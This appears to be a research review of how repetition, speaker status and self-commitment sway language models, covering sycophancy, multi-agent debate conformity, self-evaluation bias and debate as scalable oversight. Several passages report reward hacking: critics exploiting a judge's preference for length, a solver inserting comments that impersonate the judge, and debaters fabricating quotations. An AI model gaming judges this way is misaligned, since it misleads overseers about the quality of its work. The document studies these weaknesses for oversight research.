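Whether models adopted a user's wrong answer depended far more on how easily they could check it than on how the user presented it. Yang and colleagues found that models adopted wrong answers to well-established factual questions in only 1.3% of conversations. In logic puzzles, the rate was 6.4% when a single clue ruled out the user's answer and 48.0% when it took 12 or 16 clues. On the harder puzzles, models gave in 3.5% of the time when they could reliably solve the puzzle alone and 35.5% when they could not. Deferring can be reasonable when a model cannot reliably solve the puzzle, since the user may know the answer. The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum reasoning, and at that setting neither model adopted a wrong answer to a reasoning question.

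Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, compared how much a reason and the speaker's status each affect persuasion. They had a clinician propose the correct answer to about 88 medical questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o accepted the correction 36.4% of the time from a specialist who gave no reason, 58.0% from a medical student who gave one, and 89.8% from a specialist who gave one. However, plausible invented reasons for wrong answers also changed about 30% of correct decisions, so the models could not reliably tell good reasons from bad ones.

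In another test by Zhu and colleagues, a user repeated the same challenge word for word for ten turns, without giving a medical reason or an alternative diagnosis. They report that this could also affect the models' decisions.

### Repetition, the speaker and the size of the majority

When several speakers repeat a wrong answer, a model may respond to the repeated text, to who the speakers are, or to how many of them agree. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) separated these causes in six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, read inserted lines, and answered again. The table shows how often the models gave up a correct answer.

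| Inserted text | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six lines with the same wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same answer from a panel of six expert professors | 79.4% |

The neutral reminders show that added length can explain only part of the effect. Naming ordinary people made the wrong answer slightly less persuasive on average, while naming experts made it more persuasive. Most of the experts' advantage came from the introduction describing the panel, since labelling each line "Expert" added little.

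In a separate test with two of the models, Hu and Qu varied the number of lines. One version repeated the same line several times without a speaker, and the other attributed each line to a different named speaker.

| Correct answers lost | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 6 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same line, no speaker | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| Different speakers | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

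Repeating the wrong answer without attributing it to a speaker made it less persuasive, perhaps because many identical lines looked like a malfunction. Larger majorities were more persuasive up to three speakers, but six speakers were slightly less persuasive than three. Hu and Qu present the 66.5% in the first table as evidence that repeated text strongly affects models. Their second test suggests that one assertion is enough, so the 66.5% mostly measures the effect of stating an answer at all.

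This seems to conflict with Fastowski and Kasneci's finding that more copies did more damage. The difference may be that one false sentence changed few of GPT-4o's answers, which left room for further copies to have an effect, whereas a single line in Hu and Qu's test overturned nine answers in ten. Small changes to the prompt also affect the results. In another test with the same two models and question sets, six identical lines overturned 97.0% of correct answers instead of 74.7%.

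### When models read one another's answers

In cooperative multi-agent debate, models first answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and reasoning and revise their own. A majority vote decides the outcome instead of a judge, so a claim can influence the outcome only by changing the debaters' answers.

Suppose three agents, all copies of one model, must work out the original price of a coat that costs £80 after a 20% discount. Agents A and B both make the mistake of adding 20% to £80, and answer £96. Agent C correctly answers £100. Assume that these are the only possible answers and that each agent is right three times in four. C's own work then gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of £100. The other two answers change those odds as follows:

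if A and B are independent: 3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/3, or a 25% chance that £100 is right

if B's answer adds nothing to A's: 3 × 1/3 = 1, or a 50% chance

C should switch in the first case but has no reason to prefer either answer in the second. Because A and B share a model and a method, their answers are closer to the second case. C can also settle the matter by calculating 20% off £96, which is £76.80.

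If C switches anyway, the next round contains three answers of £96. Someone who counts them as independent will be about 96% confident in the wrong price, making the same mistake as the judge who counted one newspaper report three times. C's new answer adds no evidence, because C changed it only after reading the others. The correct calculation also no longer appears in the current answers.

*SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar real case, in which three copies of Qwen3-4B checked answers. When the copies disagreed at the start, incorrect reasoning from the others swayed the correct one 35% to 40% of the time. The group's overall accuracy was still only slightly lower than a single copy's (87.0% against 87.8%), because the copies discussed only the answers they initially disagreed about.

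### Shared errors

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured the effect of discussion more broadly. They had groups of three identical agents discuss questions for three rounds, using Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In a control condition called reflection, the agents reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's. The table shows the results in percentage points.

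| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, compared with a vote before discussion | +1.2 | +0.5 (not reliable) | +1.2 |
| Unanimous wrong answers, compared with reflection | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

Discussion thus improved accuracy only slightly, if at all, while all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often. When a group started with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, it settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. This helps when the majority is right, but it also spreads a mistake that two agents share.

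Batra and colleagues also used the formula for correlated sources to estimate how many independent voters the three agents were equivalent to. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, they were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of discussion, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.90 to 0.97 between the agents' correctness. After reflection, they were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. A low number is not always a sign of harm, because agents that correct one another's mistakes also end up right or wrong together, so the rise in unanimous errors is clearer evidence.

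The agents seemed to be influenced by what was said and who said it, as well as by the number of votes. In Qwen, another agent's reasoning without its final answer shifted the log odds of switching by 1.31, compared with 0.59 for the answer alone. All three models also gave more weight to a speaker's stated track record than to professional status. However, the experiment did not vary how often an agent restated an argument.

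Agents can conform without a large majority. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) studied groups of ten identical agents, which adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. Conformity was already high when each agent could read only two others.

*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) sorted 100 failed debates by hand and attributed 65% of the failures to agents reinforcing one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17%, a correct answer came up during the discussion but was not chosen as the final answer. In the remaining 18%, either correct agents gave in to a wrong consensus or the discussion deteriorated through repetition or formatting problems. However, "reinforcing" describes how the transcripts look and does not establish that repetition caused the errors.

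*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) offers a better way to identify why agents change their answers. Each agent reconsiders its answer alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning. Adding a condition in which another agent restates the same reasoning would isolate the effect of repetition.

### The ChatEval case

ChatEval applies this kind of discussion to grading. Several copies of one model discuss which of two answers is better, in roles such as critic, psychologist and scientist. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compared ChatEval with a single judge by checking how often each gave inconsistent verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

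| Model and question set | Single judge | ChatEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, easy | 12.9% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, hard | 38.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, easy | 18.0% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, hard | 64.9% | 51.8% |

Discussion made verdicts less consistent in three of the four comparisons. The researchers suggest that repeated early arguments may be one reason, along with persuasive false claims and too much redundant text. They support the repetition explanation with example transcripts, not a controlled test.

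In one transcript, three judges compare two answers about tektites, glassy objects that form in meteorite impacts. The first judge wrongly claims that the Chicxulub impact produced none and rejects the better answer for saying that it did. The other two accept this claim in their first replies, before any judge had restated a position. All three then restate their positions in a second round, and the group chooses the worse answer.

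Changes to ChatEval's format also cast doubt on repetition as the main cause. Verdicts were still less consistent than a single judge's when the researchers cut the discussion from two rounds to one, and when they had the judges speak at the same time instead of in turn. Repetition could still have made the verdicts worse, but testing that would require varying how often an argument appears while keeping everything else the same.

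## Models that evaluate their own answers

When a model checks its own work, the claim it is most likely to repeat is its own answer. If repetition alone raised the model's confidence, a model that had made a mistake would become more confident in its wrong answer the longer it reasoned.

### Where repetition enters

Suppose a model has worked out that a train arrives at 4:40. The simplest way to have it assess this answer is to ask it to state its confidence, such as "90%". Another is to put 4:40 into a new prompt as a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and measure the probability the model assigns to "True", known as P(True). In critique and revision, the model lists the faults in its draft and rewrites it, sometimes for several rounds.

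A model that reasons at length may write its answer, such as "4:40", several times before stating its confidence. A P(True) prompt includes the answer again, sometimes beside other answers the model gave to the same question. Critique and revision can fill the context with drafts that make mostly the same claims.

A model may restate an answer because it is already confident in it, rather than become confident by restating it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that a model's probabilities for the possible answers settle before it writes an answer, even when the answer it then writes is wrong.

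### Showing or hiding the first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) directly tested how seeing its earlier answer affects a model's next one. They asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked again with its first answer either visible or replaced with "xx". The second prompt also gave advice from a fictitious second model, which agreed, disagreed or offered no answer, and whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of these conditions. The table shows how often it changed its answer.

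| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| None | About 12% (implied by the averages) | 0% |
| Agreed | Almost 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

Seeing its own answer also made the model more confident. Without advice, its confidence was almost perfectly accurate when the answer was hidden, but 21 percentage points too high when the answer was visible. The increase was unjustified because the model's initial confidence already reflected whatever had led it to that answer.

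The model also overreacted to disagreement. If it is 80% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence to 63%. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would, on average. In this example, a shift that large would lower its confidence to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Agreeing advice moved its confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have. After opposing advice, the model was underconfident by 30 points when its answer was hidden and overconfident by 9 points when it was visible. Its overreaction to disagreement partly cancelled its bias towards an answer it could see, so hiding an earlier answer does not always make a model's confidence more accurate.

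Further experiments narrowed down the cause. In one, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own correct answer 8.8% of the time, so it was not copying blindly. Another experiment used invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt. The visible answer had much the same effect there, so the effect does not depend on recalling facts from training.

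In the last experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. The effect disappeared. The model switched 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The answer was as easy to read as before, so seeing it once was not enough to make the model keep it. An ideal judge would have moved slightly towards the answer, because a second model's opinion is some evidence.

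GPT-4o and o1-preview, two older OpenAI models, also kept an answer more often when it was visible than when it was hidden. The researchers did not vary how many times the answer appeared.

### Reading several of its own samples

An early experiment, reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), found a benefit from showing a model its own answers. In the paper's P(True) test, a model generated five answers to a question and then judged one of them while seeing all five. When the question was who was the third president of the United States, the five answers were James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and, twice, Thomas Jefferson. The model then had to say whether "James Monroe" was true.

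The list clearly improved the model's judgments on tasks with short answers. It helped less with computer programs and worked solutions to math problems, perhaps because two long answers rarely match word for word. The experiment did not show whether the improvement came from seeing Jefferson twice or from having alternatives to compare.

Agreement between fresh samples can be informative because each one is a new attempt at the question. Suppose the train problem has two possible answers, and a model's first answer to such problems is right 70% of the time. Different habits could lie behind that figure:

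- **Guessing.** The model understands half the problems and gets those right in 90% of attempts. On the rest it guesses and is right in 50%.
- **Misconception.** The model gets three quarters of the problems right in 90% of attempts. It misreads the rest in the same way almost every time and is right in only 10%.

If the model guesses, the chance that two fresh attempts are both right is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.53. The chance that both are wrong is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.13. Two matching answers are therefore right about 80% of the time (0.53 / 0.66). The table extends this calculation.

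| Times the answer appears | First answer restated | Fresh attempts, guessing | Fresh attempts, misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 80% | 74% |
| 3 | 70% | 87% | 75% |
| 5 | 70% | 95% | 75% |

When a model restates its answer, the repetition adds no evidence that the answer is correct. Fresh attempts at the problem could have disagreed, so their agreement suggests that the model understands the problem. But a model with a misconception will mostly reproduce it in new attempts, so even unlimited agreement cannot raise the probability that the answer is correct above 75%.

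Some systems generate several endings to the same opening lines of reasoning, so their attempts are only partly independent. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) applies the formula for correlated sources to this case. At a correlation of 0.5, eight such attempts are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two.

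Models do not always choose well among their own answers. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) drew eight answers to each question from small Qwen2.5 models, then compared asking the model to pick the best answer with taking the most common one. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, taking the most common answer was more accurate by 8.0 and 11.3 points on two sets of mathematics problems. For the model with 7 billion, it was more accurate by 2.0 and 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. Both methods used the same samples, so the smaller model lost accuracy because it chose poorly among them.

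### Does revision improve the answer or only the score?

Critique and revision generates more text than answering once, so Mirzaei compared it with using the same amount of text to generate fresh answers and taking the most common one. Even in the 7-billion-parameter model, two methods that always rewrote the answer scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower than fresh attempts. A third method let the model decide whether to retry, but the smallest model judged all its answers correct and never retried. *ATLAS* (2026) also reports that the model giving feedback often accepted the first draft.

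Revision can still improve on a model's first answer. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) tested four small models and found that revision kept correcting wrong answers over successive rounds while making only a limited number of right ones wrong. An explicit critique helped in most settings.

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that models' scores for their own work rise faster than its quality. Six models, all now old, repeatedly criticised and revised their own work. One human rater scored 50 translations from Yoruba before revision and after ten rounds, on a scale from −25 to 0. The next table shows how far each model's average score for its own work exceeded the rater's.

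| Model | Before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The translations had not measurably improved. In one case, GPT-4 and the human rater both gave the first version −11. Two revisions later, GPT-4 gave its translation a perfect 0, while the rater still gave it −11. In another task, where models wrote a text using about 30 given concepts, quality improved, but the scores the models gave themselves rose faster.

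This inflation can be explained without repetition. The models saw only the latest version and its feedback, so copies did not build up in the context. The procedure also kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, which favours drafts the model overrates. Suppose every draft deserves 10 points and the model's score is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The score of a single draft then averages 10, but the highest score among four drafts averages 11.75. Xu and colleagues found this pattern without any revision. When Mixtral picked the best of its own translations, it overrated its choice by 12.4 points with one candidate and by 18.5 with 32.

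*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of earlier drafts more directly. GPT-3.5 edited 23 college application essays for five rounds, using scores and comments from a second copy of GPT-3.5. That judge could see earlier rounds, and its scores rose well above those of human readers. Another copy, which saw one essay at a time, stayed close to the human scores, so seeing the earlier rounds mattered. But showing the judge more rounds did not always inflate its scores more. The gap between its scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of rounds, even in a setup where the judge saw three rounds instead of one. If repeated text were the main cause, that judge should have inflated its scores more. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap than GPT-3.5.

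A single earlier draft may have little effect. In their study of biases in LLM judges, Ye and colleagues had six models score a refined answer with and without its history. Each model's average score changed by less than 0.3 points, rising for four models and falling for two.

An essay's history also contains its earlier scores, which could influence the next one. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, told judges that a text was a revision and gave a random earlier score below 4 out of 5. This reliably lowered the scores that seven of the eight judges gave, by as much as 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the information reduced the effect. The judges were not scoring their own writing, and none of the earlier scores was high, so the experiment doesn't show that high scores raise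 later ones.

There is little newer evidence on inflation over many rounds. A 2026 survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, still cites the 2024 work by Xu and colleagues on models' bias towards their own outputs.

### Repetition, style or commitment

A model could rate its own answer highly for at least three reasons, each of which would affect ratings differently. If repetition is the cause, the rating should rise with the number of copies, whoever wrote them. If the model prefers its own style, it should rate the text highly on a first reading, even without knowing who wrote it. If the model is committed to its earlier choice, the rating should rise when the text is presented as the model's own answer, even if it appears only once.

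Xu and colleagues tested the effect of style by having three models reword another system's translations. All three overrated the reworded versions more than the originals, mainly because the rewording made the translations worse but the models rated them as improvements. This may reflect a failure to detect their own errors as much as a preference for their own wording.

Models differ in whether they favour their own outputs. In one test in *RefusalBench* (2025), Amazon's Nova-Pro approved 100% of its own outputs, while other models approved 84% of them. Claude Sonnet 4 approved 88% of its own outputs, while other models approved 97% of them. A strong model may be right to prefer its own work, so *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) counts such a preference as unjustified only if outside judges favour the other text.

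*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had models rate the same code in different positions in a conversation, to hold style constant. A model wrote a fix for a software bug, then rated it either in a new conversation, with the code in the user's message, or as a follow-up, with the code in its own previous turn. Automated tests showed which fixes worked.

When the code was in the user's message in a new conversation, the model rated a working fix above a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the code was in the model's previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in the same reply. The ratings of failing fixes rose most. The code appeared only once in either the user's message or the previous turn, so neither extra copies nor style alone can explain the difference. The bias largely disappeared for code that another model had written,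 so position alone did not produce it either.

In a related test, telling models who had written a piece of insecure code changed their ratings by less than about half a point out of 10. Kumaran and colleagues had found that a visible answer no longer had an effect when it was attributed to another author. A label may be able to remove a model's commitment to an answer but not create one, though differences in the tasks and models could also explain the results.

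Committing to one answer can also affect a model's answers to later questions. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted a "Yes" or "No" answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, in the model's own turn, then asked a different question about chess, such as whether it is physically demanding. The first answer shifted the second in 22 open-weight models with up to 73 billion parameters. Removing one pattern of internal activity, shared across topics, eliminated at least 83% of the effect in every model.

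The second question made a new claim, so the shift did not come from repeating the first one. Some of the shift may be reasonable, because the main prompt told the model to answer as a randomly chosen adult in a survey, and a person's first answer is evidence about their next one.

| Experiment | Comparison | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | A visible answer described as the model's own or another model's | Commitment from exposure to the text |
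| Khullar and colleagues | The same code in the model's turn or the user's | Commitment from style |
| Armstrong | "Yes" or "No" before a different question | Commitment from repetition of a claim |
| Pan and colleagues | The same essay with or without earlier rounds | The effect of history from style |
| Xu and colleagues | Another system's translations before and after rewording | Style and shared blind spots from commitment |

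None of these experiments varied only the number of times a model's answer appeared, so it is still unknown whether repeating an answer makes a model surer of it, beyond the effects of having written and chosen it. In the GPT-3 experiment, the model's second truth rating matched its first, but this does not settle the question because the model could have copied its earlier number.

A suitable experiment would show a model its answer once, several times, or once with unrelated text as long as the extra copies. It would then run all three versions again with the answer attributed to another model. If extra copies raised confidence by the same amount under both labels, repetition would be the likely cause. If they raised confidence only when the answer was labeled as the model's own, each copy might instead be reminding the model of its earlier choice.

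## What this means for supervising stronger models

A supervisor who relies on debate needs to recognise which side has the better case, but doesn't need to know the answer beforehand. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models through debate in *AI safety via debate*. Two copies of one model debate, and a person picks the copy that said the most true and useful things. The copies learn from winning and losing, much as game-playing programs learn chess by playing against themselves.

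### Why a lie should lose

Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are below 50 and how many are above. Bob knows the correct numbers are 15 and 10, so he points to the half where her count is wrong. She splits that half again, and after about six more splits they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Repeating "26" doesn't help Alice, because the verdict depends on that check.

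Many questions can't be settled by calculation. When the judge has to weigh several pieces of uncertain evidence, the central claim fails if repeating a lie persuades the judge more than refuting it dissuades the judge. The 2018 experiment could not reveal this problem because its debaters could not strengthen a claim by repeating it. They argued about which digit an image showed by revealing one true pixel per turn. With six pixels, the debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

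Irving and colleagues wanted a single exposed flaw to defeat an argument, but recognised that this rule works poorly when an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, or that one side summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that debate and similar methods still lack a good way to combine evidence whose errors are correlated. Counting copies of the same evidence as new evidence is a simple form of this problem.

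*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) dropped the rule from earlier debate theory that a debater caught lying must lose, so a refuted claim may keep some influence on the verdict. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced protocols in which the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more, but these protocols do not correct a biased judge.

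### Would the bias cancel out?

A defender of debate could reply that both sides can repeat themselves. They are copies of the same model, so neither should be better at it. Suppose each restatement moves the judge's log odds by r:

log odds for the true side = evidence for it − evidence against it + r × (its restatements − the other side's restatements)

If both sides restate their claims equally often, the last term is zero and only the evidence counts.

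A word limit changes this because each restatement takes space from another point. Suppose each side has room for six points. The true side has six pieces of evidence, each of which moves the judge's log odds by 0.5 in its favor, while the false side has only two arguments that the judge finds as strong as those. A restatement moves the log odds by 0.3.

| What the two sides do | Log odds for the true side | Probability |
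|---|---|---|
| Neither side repeats anything | 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 | 88% |
| The false side fills its four spare places with restatements | 3.0 − 2.2 = 0.8 | 69% |
| Both sides make two arguments and four restatements | 2.2 − 2.2 = 0 | 50% |
| The true side uses two places to refute both false arguments, which also removes the effect of the restatements | 2.0 − 0 = 2.0 | 88% |
| The true side does the same, but the restatements keep their effect | 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 | 69% |

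In the second row, the side with less evidence gains more from repetition because it has nothing else to fill the space with. In the third, the bias cancels exactly, but the judge can only guess because restatements have replaced the evidence that distinguished the two sides. The last two rows show that the outcome can depend on whether refuting a claim also removes the effect of repeating it.

These numbers are invented, and some steps have better evidence than others. In the first experiment on people, repetition raised belief in false trivia at least as much as in true trivia, which gives some support to the idea that each restatement helps both sides equally. Nobody has tested this in a debate. The two sides also may not repeat themselves equally often, since the weaker debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment repeated quotations more. Under a word limit, repeating a point leaves less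 room for anything else, but no experiment has measured whether the side with less evidence gains more from repetition.

We also don't know whether an opponent can undo the effect by pointing out the repetition. In the detective debates, people who correctly named the manipulated side chose it less often. But Liu and colleagues left the opponent's turns unchanged, so no opponent objected to the manipulation.

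### From one verdict to many

A judge's small bias matters much more when a developer trains a model on the verdicts than when someone reads a single verdict. Suppose a judge approves plain answers 45% of the time and equally good answers that restate their main claim 55% of the time. Restating the claim then changes the verdict in one case in ten.

Suppose a developer keeps only the approved answers, trains the model to imitate them, and repeats the process with the new model. In each round, the odds that the model restates its claim grow by a factor of 55/45, or about 1.22. A model that at first restated its claim in 5% of its answers would do so in 28% after 10 rounds, 74% after 20 and 96% after 30, without its answers becoming any more accurate.

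Errors unrelated to style would not have this effect. If the judge approved half of all answers at random, the odds would be multiplied by 1, so the share would stay near 5%. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but robustness to scattered errors would not protect a model from a bias that always favors the same style.

Training can also change which questions reach the judge. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on debate theory, considers a judge who is wrong on a small fraction of the questions people normally ask. Trained debaters might steer most of their debates towards those questions. The post proposes letting one debater overrule the judge on a limited share of questions, so that the other can win only with an argument that holds even if the judge is wrong that often. This remedy assumes that the judge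 errs on only a small share of questions, so it may not help if the judge's opinion shifts slightly after every restatement.

The same bias can later affect evidence about whether a model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers by AI agents, each suggesting that the next model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. Agents trained on the same reward model inherit its biases, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

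### Does training on model verdicts produce redundant text?

Training often produces longer text. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, the average answer grew to about 4,900 tokens, from about 1,900 on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones. This happened with every judge used for training on those questions. The paper does not establish how much of the added text was useful.

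*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) provides the most direct observation of repetition. It trained models to write realistic conversation using scores from Qwen2.5-3B. The models learned to copy recent turns word for word and to reaffirm details unnecessarily. A reward based on length led them to exploit the judge in other ways. These habits worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, a much stronger judge. But the paper gives examples without counting how often they occur, and it doesn't separate the effect of repetition from the judge's apparent preference for long replies.

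Training can reduce redundancy. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) measured how often Qwen3-4B repeated sequences of words. The score rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after training with rewards from a grading rubric, but fell to 7.52 with a method that added a curriculum and compared answers in pairs. The measure would miss most claims restated in new words.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows both the danger and a partial remedy. One copy of a model solved mathematics problems and another criticised the solutions. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic received the rest. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. The researchers do not report how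 much of that text was repetition.

Word limits of 150 or less stopped the critic from dominating. The solver's accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when trained without a critic and 77.3% when trained with an exact answer checker. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak under debate, whereas without a critic it fell while the judge's scores kept rising. The solver trained without a critic had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

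This is good evidence that debate can make training harder to exploit, at least in mathematics. It also shows that debate without limits can teach the critic to exploit the judge instead. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic still learned to win with spurious objections.

### How well debate works overall

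Most experiments on debate test judges without training the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) compared several procedures on nine tasks, including reading, mathematics and code. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate helped more than letting the judge answer alone when only the debaters could read the source article, but results on other tasks were mixed.

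In the study, models could also choose which answer to defend. Judges in consultancy were equally convinced whether the model chose correctly or not. In debate, they were much better at recognising a wrong choice, though slightly worse at accepting a correct one.

Debate has also helped people with strong prior beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims after reading arguments by GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources.

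| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Consultancy, mainstream views | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Debate, sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, sceptical views | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Both groups gained about seven points from debate. The sceptics also gained from consultancy, so the final 4.7-point difference between the two procedures was not statistically significant for them. Model judges were 69.8% accurate with debate, and 78.5% when prompted to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. Carro and colleagues' later results were less favourable to model judges, so debate has not helped people and models equally.

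Elasky and colleagues studied a harder case for debate, where the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming and visual logic problems. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. Debate beat consultancy by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points in three of the five pairings. In the other two, the differences were 1.4 and −0.2 points, too small to distinguish from no effect.

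Where debate helped, it mostly made judges better at rejecting wrong answers. They approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is especially useful for training, because approving a wrong answer rewards the reasoning that produced it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe an example from their own work in *When does debate help a weak judge?* A program had to build a tree of n points whose subtree sizes added to s. It rejected only totals smaller than n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge accepted the program until the critic pointed to the case n = 3 and s = 3, where the total must be at least 5. The judge checked this and changed its verdict.

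Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, before either side had a chance to repeat itself. In the three successful pairings, removing all later speeches left the judge's verdict unchanged in 94% to 99% of cases. The later speeches did not change overall accuracy, so any effect of repetition in them was either small or offset by something else.

In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judges checked less when a critic was present. gpt-oss-20B did some checking in 82% of its correct verdicts with consultancy and 31% with debate. Judges that check less may also be more easily swayed by repetition. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings.

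### Choosing a protocol

Fewer rounds are a sensible default when a developer uses debate to label finished answers. Elasky and colleagues' result supports this, and Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that the number of turns had little effect. In the 2026 training experiments, adding a rebuttal had no benefit with the standard judge. But when the researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, a rebuttal helped it stay accurate for longer. A weak judge may therefore need the extra round, even though it creates more room for repetition.

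Equal length is worth enforcing because it removes an advantage that critics have already learned to exploit. It does not stop a debater from repeating a claim within the limit, and it can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly, as happened with the 150-word limit. Correcting scores for length afterwards, as AlpacaEval does, does not address repetition either.

Developers could merge duplicate claims before the judge reads the transcript, though a program would miss many paraphrases. The merged transcript should still show who made each claim, so that concessions stay visible, and should keep any sentence that applies an old point to a new objection. No published experiment has tested merging duplicate claims in debates.

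Labelling shared sources helps if the judge weighs the labels correctly, as Opus 5.5 and Sol did. Count-once instructions can lead the judge to discard new evidence. In a debate, the opponent could challenge the labels, for example by showing that three reports come from the same witness. This would fit Irving and colleagues' suggestion that one side summarise the evidence and the other attack the summary. Developers could also train the judge to ignore repetition, as Schuster and colleagues did with Gemma, but they would have to check that it still responds to independent agreement.

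Requiring new evidence in every turn addresses repetition most directly, but it may lead a debater with nothing left to say to invent evidence. Critics facing the weakened judge in the 2026 training experiments fabricated quotations. The rule would be safer if a program verified quotations, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, and if a debater could pass without penalty.

Directing the judge's attention to evidence may also help. In the detective study, people who explained their verdict in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Participants weren't assigned to focus on this evidence, so better judges may have been more likely to do so.

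### An audit for repetition

Elasky and colleagues recommend two checks before using debate on a new kind of question. On a small set of questions with known answers, the critic should be better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the transcripts should show the judge checking the critic's points. These checks would not measure how much the judge's view changes when a debater repeats a claim.

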